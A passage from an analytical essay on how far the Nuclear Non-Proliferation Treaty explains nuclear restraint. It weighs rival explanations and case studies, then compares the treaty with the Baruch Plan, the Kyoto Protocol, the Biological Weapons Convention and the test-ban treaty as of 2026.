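McNamara's list of eight countries was a good guess, since four of them went on to acquire nuclear weapons. China tested a bomb in 1964, Israel had one by 1967, India tested in 1974, and South Africa later built six and dismantled them. The rest of his forecast failed. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Of the states that have acquired them since his forecast, only Pakistan and North Korea were not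 on his list. The question is therefore why Sweden, Australia, Japan, West Germany and the larger group that McNamara expected to follow them refrained from building nuclear weapons.

The idea that states should not acquire nuclear weapons is older than the NPT. In December 1961 the United Nations General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement that states without nuclear weapons would not acquire them and states with them would not help others do so. These commitments became the core of Articles I and II of the NPT. The vote committed governments to nothing, and Sweden voted in favour while its scientists were still studying the bomb. But the resolution means that the treaty strengthened an expectation that already existed in a weak form.

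### The bargain, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides its parties into two classes. A state that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 is a nuclear-weapon state, and every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear state to make them. |
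| II | Non-nuclear states may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. |
| III | Non-nuclear states must accept IAEA safeguards. No party may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards apply to the material. |
| IV | All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those that can should share the technology. |
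| VI | All parties must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. |
| X | A party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. After 25 years, a conference decides how long the treaty will last. |

These obligations vary greatly in precision. Inspectors can check much of Article II, whereas Article VI has no timetable and no test of good faith. Article IV allows a member to enrich uranium or separate plutonium under safeguards, and so come close to a weapon without breaking the rules.

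The 25-year limit in Article X gave non-nuclear states some leverage, since they could threaten to let the treaty lapse. They gave up that leverage in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely and the nuclear-weapon states agreed in return to a set of disarmament principles and a stronger review process. Potter, who was there as an adviser to Kyrgyzstan, recalls that more than a hundred governments described how the treaty benefited them, almost unanimously and with apparent sincerity. Since then, dissatisfied members have been able only to complain or leave.

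### Three ways a treaty could produce restraint

Some governments want a bomb mainly because they fear that a rival will get one. Suppose each of two rivals values neither having the bomb at 10, being the only one to have it at 8, both having it at 4, and being the only one without it at 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, a state can expect 10*p* if it holds back too, and 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) if it builds. Holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds. A treaty with inspections can raise *p* past that point, and then neither builds, even though their preferences haven't changed. But if a state values being the only one with a bomb at 12, building is better whatever the rival does, so this kind of reassurance can work on governments that are afraid of a rival but not on those that want the bomb to gain an advantage.

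Countries can reassure each other about their nuclear programs without the NPT. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspection agency in 1991, before Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. But Potter thinks it extremely doubtful that a worldwide system of safeguards as strict as today's would have developed without the treaty.

A treaty can also change the status that a weapon confers. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey observed that every country able to build a bomb had done so, and many people thought it normal for a major power to have one. Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) argues that the NPT changed how elites in Japan and Egypt valued nuclear weapons. Müller and Schmidt find that the share of states with weapons activities fell after 1960 and attribute this partly to the Irish resolution. In their view, countries that became independent after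 the resolution saw being non-nuclear as the mark of a good international citizen.

The falling share of states with weapons programmes is weaker evidence than it looks, because dozens of colonies became independent in these years and few of them had a reactor. If 12 out of 100 states have weapons programmes and 50 states without any nuclear industry then appear, the share drops from 12 to 8 percent even though no state has ended its programme. Müller and Schmidt's better evidence is that several older states ended their programmes in the same period.

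The third mechanism works inside governments. The political scientist Scott Sagan described the NPT as a tool for domestic actors who oppose nuclear weapons. A finance minister who dislikes a weapons programme can say that it would break a treaty and put imports of reactor fuel at risk, without having to win the argument about whether the country needs a bomb. Rublee adds that commitments under the treaty "grew legs", because they created offices, budgets and officials with a stake in them. A forecasting project that Potter helped to run found such effects in its case studies of Japan, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine, but the treaty seemed to matter much less in Australia, Iran, Syria and Venezuela. Few of the studies found that norms alone explained much.

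### Rival explanations

Francis Gavin's *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) argues that the United States has worked since 1945 to keep the bomb from its friends as well as its enemies. The NPT was one of its tools, along with security guarantees, arms sales, pressure and sometimes threats of force. This fits the fact that many rich American allies could have built a bomb and did not. But Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007), a comparison of nine states in East Asia and the Middle East, finds that Japan's interest in nuclear weapons did not rise and fall with the reliability of the American guarantee. It also notes that American and Soviet commitments did not stop Israel, Pakistan or North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. Solingen gives more weight to whether a country's rulers depended on foreign trade and investment.

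Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that sanctions work mostly by deterring countries from starting weapons programmes, which is hard to observe. American laws of 1976 and 1977 made it likely that a country with a weapons programme would lose American aid. Governments that depended on the United States then had good reason not to start one, so the programmes that remained belonged to isolated states that sanctions could hardly hurt. Anyone who judges sanctions by those cases will conclude that they fail. Downs and colleagues describe a similar selection effect for treaties, but this one makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

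Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), argue that the superpowers cooperated because both were better off if neither side's clients had the bomb, even though each might have tolerated one in the hands of its own. Each restrained its clients on the understanding that the other would do the same. On this view, the treaty resembles a cartel agreement, and its non-nuclear members signed because both of their possible protectors wanted them to. The theory explains cooperation during the Cold War better than it explains why restraint lasted after the Soviet Union disappeared.

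Jacques Hymans doubts that the treaty had many states to restrain. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), he argues that building a bomb is such a drastic decision that only a rare kind of leader makes it, one who combines fear of an outside enemy with great national pride. If the treaty had been stopping many states that wanted the bomb, he reasons, far more should have built it before the treaty existed. The record only partly supports him. Six states acquired the bomb in the 25 years up to 1970, or about one every four years. Four have done so since, or one every fourteen years, although many more countries have had the means. Something slowed the spread, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it was the treaty.

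### Sweden and South Korea

Sweden's military researchers began work on nuclear weapons in 1945. In 1957, American intelligence estimated that Sweden would probably produce its first weapons in about 1961. The head of the armed forces wanted them, but the governing Social Democrats were split, and their women's organisation campaigned against the bomb. The government put off the decision and let some research continue. By the mid-1960s the military had lost interest, largely because a bomb would have taken money from its aircraft and other conventional forces. Cheap American reactor fuel, which came with safeguards, had also undercut the plan for Swedish reactors that could have supplied plutonium. Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968.

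The NPT cannot have caused Sweden's decision not to build a bomb, which was nearly complete before the treaty opened for signature. Swedish diplomats helped negotiate the treaty, and it made their country's existing restraint harder to reverse. A norm in a looser sense does help explain the outcome, because Swedish opponents of the bomb used the international campaign against proliferation in their arguments at home. The rival explanations also have problems in Sweden's case. Sweden was neutral and had no formal security guarantee, although its planners expected Western help in a war. The sanctions laws that Miller discusses came a decade later. Hymans's account of leaders can explain why Sweden never built a bomb but not why its policy changed, because Tage Erlander was prime minister from 1946 to 1969.

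South Korea's programme began after the United States decided to withdraw about 20,000 soldiers, who left in 1971. President Park Chung-hee started secret weapons research and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, under pressure from the United States and Canada, but went on with the purchase. American officials then warned that South Korea could lose loans for a nuclear power station and damage the alliance if it bought the plant. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

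Gavin's account explains the South Korean case well, since a weaker American guarantee set off the programme and American pressure stopped it. The case also fits Miller's reasoning, though the threat came before the laws he stresses. Norms explain very little, because Park's government joined the treaty while it was working on a bomb. The Americans also demanded more than the treaty required, since Article IV would have let South Korea run the plant under safeguards. Trade made South Korea vulnerable to this pressure, as it did in the ozone negotiations.

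### What the statistics can show

The selection effect makes a simple comparison of members with non-members misleading. Suppose the treaty has no effect, and 90 states with no interest in a bomb all join it. Ten other states are interested, each with a 10 percent chance of starting a programme in any year, and five of them join. Members will then start programmes at a rate of about 0.5 percent a year and non-members at 10 percent, so the treaty will seem to cut the rate by 95 percent.

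The remedy is to compare only states that are interested in nuclear weapons. If researchers could identify the ten interested states, they would find a rate of 10 percent both inside and outside the treaty and correctly conclude that it had no effect. But governments hide their interest. Suppose researchers can only narrow the field to 20 states that look as if they might want a bomb, of which ten really do. The rate would be 3.3 percent among the 15 treaty members in this group and 10 percent among the five non-members, so the treaty would still seem to cut the rate by two-thirds even though it had no effect.

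There is good evidence that states sorted themselves this way. Potter reports that Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar studied when countries joined the treaty between 1968 and 2000. They found that states in safe surroundings, or without the means to build a bomb, tended to join early, and states with more to give up joined late.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the best-known attempt to solve this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). For each country in each year, they estimated the probability that it would have ratified the NPT. They then matched country-years of members with those of non-members that were similar on this and other measures. The estimated probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members. They also found that members were less likely to acquire a weapon.

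*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can answer the question. The study's matching can account only for differences that researchers can observe. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggest that a hidden difference between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse the result, but a smaller one could still explain part of it. The data are also thin, since few states have ever built a bomb and historians disagree about when secret programmes began and ended. Of 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

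The other studies also disagree about how the treaty might work. Philipp Bleek found that signing made no difference to whether a state started a weapons programme, but that members that had started one were less likely to finish it. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found members only slightly less inclined to pursue a weapon, and concluded that the nuclear technology the treaty helps to spread cancels out this benefit.

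None of these designs can separate the effect of the treaty from that of the pressure that came with it. South Korea both joined the treaty and gave up its French plant under American pressure, but in a dataset it appears as a member that stopped pursuing nuclear weapons, so its decision is attributed to the treaty. Comparing members with non-members will also understate the norm's effect if the norm restrained non-members too, as it may have done in Brazil before 1998.

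The norm has a mixed record on the three tests for a built condition. It does fairly well on baseline, because it was weak in 1961 and much stronger by 1995. Its route through domestic politics can be traced in several countries. The counterfactual is harder to establish. Lawrence Scheinman wrote in 1990 that almost every national decision could be explained by something other than the NPT, yet he still called the treaty necessary for non-proliferation. The first claim makes the second hard to support. It seems more likely that the treaty made restraint easier to choose and harder to abandon, and that most members already had other reasons to find restraint attractive.

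### How India and North Korea changed the regime

India never joined the NPT, so its 1974 nuclear test did not violate the treaty. India still called the device a "peaceful nuclear explosive", which suggests that even a country outside the treaty felt some need to justify itself, though India also wanted to keep its foreign nuclear suppliers. The test caused alarm. A year later, the CIA listed ten more countries that might build a bomb, whereas an earlier forecast for 1966 to 1976 had included only one.

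In response, the main exporters founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which could include exporters that the treaty did not bind. Article III binds only parties, and France, a major exporter, did not join the treaty until 1992. Asterisk recounts that the group began as the London Club and agreed on voluntary guidelines, which members then wrote into their own laws. In 1978 France backed out of a contract to build a reprocessing plant for Pakistan. Pakistan still got the bomb by enriching uranium with centrifuges copied from European designs and built partly with parts from European companies. The controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, which gave undecided governments another reason to hold back.

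In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group weakened the incentive it had created to join the NPT. At the request of the United States, it exempted India from the rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, so India could import reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. This made staying outside the NPT more attractive, whereas the Montreal Protocol had made staying outside worse as its membership grew. Officials from several recent members of the NPT told Potter privately that their governments would have hesitated to join if they had foreseen the deal. No state has left the treaty since, so the main damage may be that members are less willing to accept new obligations.

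North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, after the IAEA asked for a special inspection, and suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and claimed it needed to wait only the one remaining day. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

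CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that North Korea is the only state to have withdrawn, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That is narrowly true, but North Korea separated plutonium while it was a member, which showed that a government could use its years in the treaty to prepare for leaving. Still, the wider spread of weapons that many people feared did not follow. Japan and South Korea stayed in the treaty without weapons of their own, although both are within range of North Korea's missiles.

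### The norm in 2026

The parties normally review the treaty every five years and adopt a final document only by consensus. They last managed this in 2010, according to Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without a final document, the third failure in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a major obstacle was a draft sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats said that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

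Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that the conference once again deadlocked over a single regional issue and should not focus on such issues. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks the dispute over Iran hid the draft's own shortcomings. Deletions from the draft support Wan's view. By the end, it had lost its expressions of concern about North Korea and its direct call for talks between the United States and Russia on a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired in February. When Viet asked for agreement only on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

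Still, whether a review conference agrees on a final document is a poor measure of the norm. The 2005 conference also ended without a substantive result, and no wave of new weapons programmes followed. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) notes that governments in New York fought over whom to blame, and that Iran maintains its programme is civilian. A state that denies wanting a bomb, truthfully or not, is acting as if the norm applies to it.

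The oldest complaint about the treaty is that the nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of the bargain under Article VI. Chatham House reports that all five had calls for them to begin disarmament negotiations removed, along with milder requests for openness about their arsenals. They can point to large reductions since the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union alone had some 57,000 warheads. All nine nuclear-armed states together had 12,241 in January 2025. But the end of the Cold War did more to bring about that decline than Article VI, and several arsenals are growing again. *A Broken Bargain?*, from the British research group BASIC, argues that governments increasingly see the treaty's obligations as separate rather than as parts of one exchange.

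Few if any states seem to have built a bomb because others failed to disarm. Pakistan and North Korea had much more direct reasons. Resentment over this failure has more clearly hindered attempts to tighten the regime. Egypt, South Africa and other non-aligned countries have resisted stricter safeguards and limits on enrichment, which they regard as new burdens on states that have already kept their promises.

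Iran could test the norm more severely by leaving. In June 2025, after Israel's first attacks, its foreign ministry said that parliament was preparing a bill to withdraw from the NPT. Iran was still a party at the 2026 conference. If it gave notice under Article X, it could cite the attacks as the extraordinary events that the article requires, and other governments would have three months to respond. Its withdrawal would differ from North Korea's because two nuclear-armed states had bombed its safeguarded facilities while it was a member. Other governments might conclude that membership offers little protection, or that hiding nuclear work invites attack. Potter's project found in 2010 that an Iranian exit would by itself push few countries towards a bomb, but that finding predates these wars and comes from a time when American security guarantees looked firmer.

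Doubts about those guarantees have revived the subject among American allies. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that his country should look at opportunities related to nuclear weapons. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that, less than two months before the 2026 conference, France's president announced a "forward deterrence" policy that extends nuclear cooperation to eight European partners. The conference's draft had mentioned such arrangements between nuclear-armed states and their allies, but the fourth version omitted the passage. Wider French protection could reduce allies' demand for bombs of their own, as American protection may have done, but it also shows other states that Europe's governments still value nuclear weapons.

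In polls, roughly three-quarters of South Koreans say their country should have its own bomb. President Yoon Suk Yeol raised the possibility in January 2023. Three months later he reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT, in a declaration that also gave his government a larger voice in American nuclear planning. Public support falls considerably when pollsters mention sanctions or damage to the alliance, as one would expect from Miller's and Gavin's accounts.

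## Why did other attempts to build conditions fail or stall?

The NPT had the support of both superpowers when it opened for signature. Twenty-two years earlier, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, it had proposed a much more ambitious system of control, which the Soviet Union rejected. Later agreements on greenhouse gases, biological weapons and nuclear tests attracted wide support, but each struggled to establish a condition that the ozone and nuclear regimes had built.

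### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors could not police rival national nuclear programmes, because plants built for peaceful purposes would bring a country too close to a bomb. They proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations. He added punishments for violators, which no country could escape by using its Security Council veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

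The Baruch Plan needed a trusted way to inspect a closed country and some confidence between Washington and Moscow, and neither existed. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with governments banning and destroying nuclear weapons before setting up controls. Each order put nearly all the risk on one side. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory while the United States still had bombs. If the United States had then abandoned the plan, it would have kept its bombs and gained a map of Soviet uranium deposits. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

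In December 1946 a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, which never came. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb.

Researchers disagree somewhat about why the American plan failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, say that Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will never regard such a proposal as fair. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom she also reviews, add other causes: worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. They think the shock of the bomb made leaders willing, between 1944 and 1951, to discuss ideas that would normally have seemed naive. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, so a fairer plan might have failed too. The American plan also had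 no partial version that two suspicious governments could have tried first. The IAEA, by contrast, began eleven years later with research reactors and a few tonnes of uranium.

### Kyoto's penalty

Before they negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, governments had tried to limit greenhouse gases through promises alone. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20 percent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to meet this target, but none did. By 2004 global emissions had risen by 32 percent.

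The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of each industrialised country, requiring an average cut of about 5 percent over 2008 to 2012, measured in most cases against 1990 levels. Its supporters expected later agreements to lower these limits and developing countries to accept limits eventually. Like the ozone treaty, the protocol was therefore designed to tighten over time.

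Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require large cuts, and that solving one of these problems tends to make another worse. The United States said that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, and it faced no penalty for staying out. Canada and Japan then worried that emissions would shift to countries without limits, and they insisted on generous credit for the carbon that their forests absorb. They joined, but the total cut shrank. Developing countries joined because they had no limits to meet. Russia's limit was its 1990 level, and its emissions in 2005 were nearly 29 percent below that because its economy had collapsed. It could sell the unused part of its limit to other countries, which could then comply without any fall in global emissions.

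Members that broke their limits had to make a bigger cut later as a penalty. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in the first period had to make up that amount in the next period, plus another 30 tonnes. Barrett objects that the country has to inflict this punishment on itself and has several ways to avoid it.

A country that exceeded its limit can most easily escape the penalty in the next negotiation, because no limit applies to a country that has not accepted it. Suppose a reasonable limit for the next period would be 900 tonnes. With a penalty of 130 tonnes, the country should emit no more than 770. But it can refuse to join the next agreement unless its limit is 1,030 tonnes. After the penalty it may then emit 900 tonnes, as if it had never broken the rules. If the other countries refuse to give it a generous limit, it can accept a strict one, miss it again and carry the penalty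 forward. The penalty was also not legally binding. Under Article 18 of the protocol, making it binding would have required an amendment, which would have applied only to the countries that ratified it.

Other members could punish a violator only by suspending its right to trade emission permits. Barrett doubts they would have done so. Shutting out a large seller would raise the price for every country that needed to buy permits, and shutting out a large buyer would lower the price for the remaining sellers. Either way, some compliant members would lose money, whereas a member of the ozone treaty that banned imports of CFCs protected its own industry.

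Canada tested the system. It had promised to cut emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 percentage points above that target, and its government gave up on meeting it. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, left a year later, and never paid a penalty.

Barrett wrote before Kyoto's first period was over, and he was too pessimistic about compliance. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen reported in 2016 that all 36 countries that stayed in the protocol with binding limits complied, nine of them only by using its trading schemes. But much of the overall success came from surplus emission allowances in Russia and eastern Europe, so the result is what Downs and colleagues would expect of a shallow treaty. Barrett's criticisms of Kyoto's membership and modest cuts have held up better.

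Adding a workable trade ban would have been difficult. Emissions come from making almost everything, so customs officers would need to know how a factory had produced each item and where its electricity came from. The parties to the ozone treaty gave up on a much easier version of this task. A blunter ban on all trade with countries outside the agreement would need to be severe to work, and those countries might not believe the threat or might retaliate.

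Barrett instead recommends separate agreements for individual gases and sectors. HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a refrigerant, shows why. Under one of Kyoto's schemes, companies in developing countries could earn credits by destroying the gas. Some could make almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to produce more of it. Michael Wara calculated that paying directly to eliminate the gas would cost less than €100 million and save €4.6 billion in credits. Such a payment would have resembled those of the ozone fund.

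### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the violation in 1992.

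Negotiators began work in 1995 on a protocol that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The talks stopped after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of companies and of American biodefence research.

The American objection about cheating had some force. Inspectors can check a nuclear plant by comparing its opening and closing stocks of plutonium, but this method does not work for bacteria because they multiply. A laboratory could divert a single vial and grow a weapon from it. The same tank can also produce a vaccine one month and anthrax the next. Commercial secrecy seems a weaker objection, because the Chemical Weapons Convention had let inspectors into private chemical plants since 1997.

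After 2001 the convention had no organisation that could work on these difficulties. Its support unit, which opened in 2007, has had only three or four staff. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and the group has to finish before their next review conference in 2027. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) covers the negotiations day by day. At the end of August 2026, delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report.

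That percentage makes the group look closer to success than it is. All agreement is provisional until delegations accept the whole report by consensus. In August some delegations objected in the main meeting to wording they had approved in informal talks. The missing text also covers some of the most difficult subjects. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* describes how states still disagree about controls on transfers of biological materials and equipment, which some consider necessary for security and others see as a barrier to peaceful research. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned language about legally binding verification.

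The final session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if it succeeds, inspections will not follow soon, because on verification the draft would only set up another group to discuss the options. The draft would also create one mechanism for scientific advice and another for international cooperation. It would enlarge the support unit too, although CBW Events (2026) reported that negotiators left the number of new staff blank in February. The Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference warned in August that failure could make the whole process implode.

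The convention has done some good. CBW Events points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the convention a major share of the credit. But President Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought them of little military use, so some of the restraint predated the convention. Because the convention has no inspectors, it is also hard to know how much restraint there has been.

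### The test ban's monitoring network

Governments began preparing to verify a ban on nuclear tests long before they had one. In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to discuss how to detect secret explosions. The treaty that followed in 1963 left out underground tests, partly because negotiators thought instruments could not reliably tell them from earthquakes. In July 1976 a UN disarmament body in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts. A progress report by the Conference on Disarmament (1991) describes the group's origin and later work. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, supplied the group's scientific secretary throughout its twenty years.

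The group worked out how countries could exchange measurements and then tested its methods in large international experiments. Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, treats this work as developing the concept for the system that the test-ban treaty later adopted. When political interest in a complete ban returned in the 1990s, negotiators therefore had a tested design and specialists who had worked together for years.

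The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Its preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, has since built most of a network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations measure ground shaking, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. At the end of 2025, 293 stations were certified, eight more were finished but uncertified, and work had not started on 13, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). All 11 ocean stations and 45 of the 50 main seismic stations were certified.

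North Korea's nuclear explosions have been the network's most important tests. The first, in October 2006, was small, and the network was only about 60 percent operational, but 22 stations recorded it. Two weeks later, a station in Canada, 7,500 km away, detected radioactive xenon, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear. According to the CTBTO, 61 stations detected the second explosion, in 2009, and 96 detected the third, in 2013. More than 100 facilities recorded the sixth and largest, in September 2017. The numbers rose because the network grew and the explosions became larger.

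The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, but no station found radioactive material after the 2009 test. Confirming that the explosion was nuclear therefore required other evidence, including North Korea's own announcement. The network could also miss very small explosions. On-site inspections could help settle such cases, but the treaty permits them only after it enters into force. They would also need approval from a 51-member executive council (Peace and Health Blog, 2026), which does not exist yet.

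The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force only when 44 named countries with nuclear technology have all ratified it. By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the CTBTO (2026), but nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia has withdrawn its ratification, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

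This rule protects members from being bound while a nuclear rival is free to test, but it gives each of the 44 countries a veto. If each had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 percent. But their decisions depend on one another, which may make the odds worse, since Pakistan can wait for India, and China can wait for the United States. No single small country could have blocked the ozone treaty in this way.

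The United States signed on the first day, but in October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that American weapons might need testing again. The monitoring network had hardly begun operating at the time. Its performance from 2006 onwards partly answered the first objection, but the Senate never voted again. Party politics also affected the vote, so a finished network might not have changed the outcome.

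Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it wanted the same status as the United States. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in 2026 that Russia had nevertheless kept sending data from its 32 facilities, the last of which was certified a month after the withdrawal. At the time of the interview, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were in Namibia practising the inspections that the treaty does not yet allow.

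The expectation that states will not test has lasted longer than the political support for the treaty. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the five decades before 1996. The CTBTO counts ten occasions since then, and only North Korea has tested in this century. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, so some of the restraint came before the treaty. Countries that had powerful computers and had already tested many times also had less need to test again. The treaty and its monitoring network probably made it harder to resume testing.

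They may not be enough. President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American tests, citing suspected Russian and Chinese tests of very low yield. In September 2026, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* noted that his administration had taken no steps to do so that year but was probably still considering its options. Russia says it will test if the United States does, and Floyd told Kommersant that one major power's test could cause a "domino effect". The network cannot by itself settle the accusations against Russia and China. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who then ran the American nuclear weapons agency, proposed that countries use radiation detectors to observe one another's permitted experiments. This would build some of the missing capacity without waiting for nine ratifications.

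Maintaining the network also takes money. The CTBTO has nearly 300 staff and spends about $130 million a year, but its members froze its budget for 2026 and 2027 without adjusting for inflation. The organisation postponed replacing equipment for years, and some of it is now near or past the end of its useful life.

### Which factors separate success from failure?

Six features might explain why some regimes built conditions that lasted: enforcement that benefits the country carrying it out, modest first duties that are easy to tighten, a small number of countries or companies supplying the technology, support from the strongest states, lasting funds and staff, and enough time. The entries below are judgements, and a reader could reasonably disagree with several of them.

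| Case | Enforcement pays | Duties tightened | Few suppliers | Strongest states support it | Lasting funds and staff | Years | Did what it built last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 39 | Yes |
| IAEA safeguards | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 69 | Mostly |
| NPT | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Through the IAEA | 58 | Mostly |
| Baruch Plan | No | No | Yes | Divided | No | 3 | Built nothing |
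| Kyoto Protocol | No | Planned | No | Divided | Partly | 15 | Little |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | No | At first | No | 54 | Unclear |
| Test-ban treaty | No | No | Yes | At first | Yes | 30 | Network, but no legal force |

The amount of time available explains the least about why these attempts failed or stalled. The Biological Weapons Convention has had more than half a century, while the ozone treaty achieved most of its results in about ten years. Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare, as the seismologists did, and political opportunities can pass before the preparation is finished.

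Having few suppliers probably helps but is clearly not enough. All three of the more successful regimes dealt with technology that few countries or companies could supply. But in 1946 only one country had the bomb, which made agreement harder because any freeze would have favoured that country. Few states have ever been able to test a nuclear weapon, yet the test ban is still not in force.

Money and staff seem to matter most for the capacity to verify. The CTBTO received both before its treaty became law and built a worldwide monitoring network, while the Biological Weapons Convention had a handful of officials and no inspectors. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear explosions produce seismic waves, which makes them easier to detect from a distance than bacterial cultures. The network also produced good evidence about North Korea's nuclear tests, but this did not bring India or the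 United States into the test ban treaty.

A plan to tighten a treaty's rules over time depends on falling costs and on who can block the next step. Such a plan did not help the Kyoto Protocol. Its next step needed the fresh consent of countries for which cuts had not become much cheaper, and its first limits expired after five years, although a coal-fired power station lasts 40 or 50. The ozone treaty's cuts were permanent, substitutes were becoming available, and a two-thirds vote could speed up the schedule for everyone. The biological weapons negotiations need consensus, so one delegation can block even a small step.

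The remaining two conditions, enforcement and the support of the strongest states, most clearly separate the successes from the failures in the table. In the nuclear cases, enforcement was only partly in the enforcers' interest. Exporters that insisted on safeguards could lose sales, though the United States benefited from keeping its allies from acquiring nuclear weapons. The early history of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that support from powerful governments is not enough, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all sponsored it and the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. There is no case in which enforcement worked without powerful sponsors, because the strongest states usually have to do the enforcing. We can't tell from the table how much each condition matters separately.

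Seven cases are also far too few to test six explanations. Even with only yes-or-no answers, the first five features could combine in 32 ways. The IAEA and the NPT are not really separate cases, since the treaty relies on the agency's inspectors. All seven cases are well known, so the sample leaves out unremarkable agreements that worked and proposals that have been forgotten. Knowing that a regime failed also makes it easy to find a feature it lacked.

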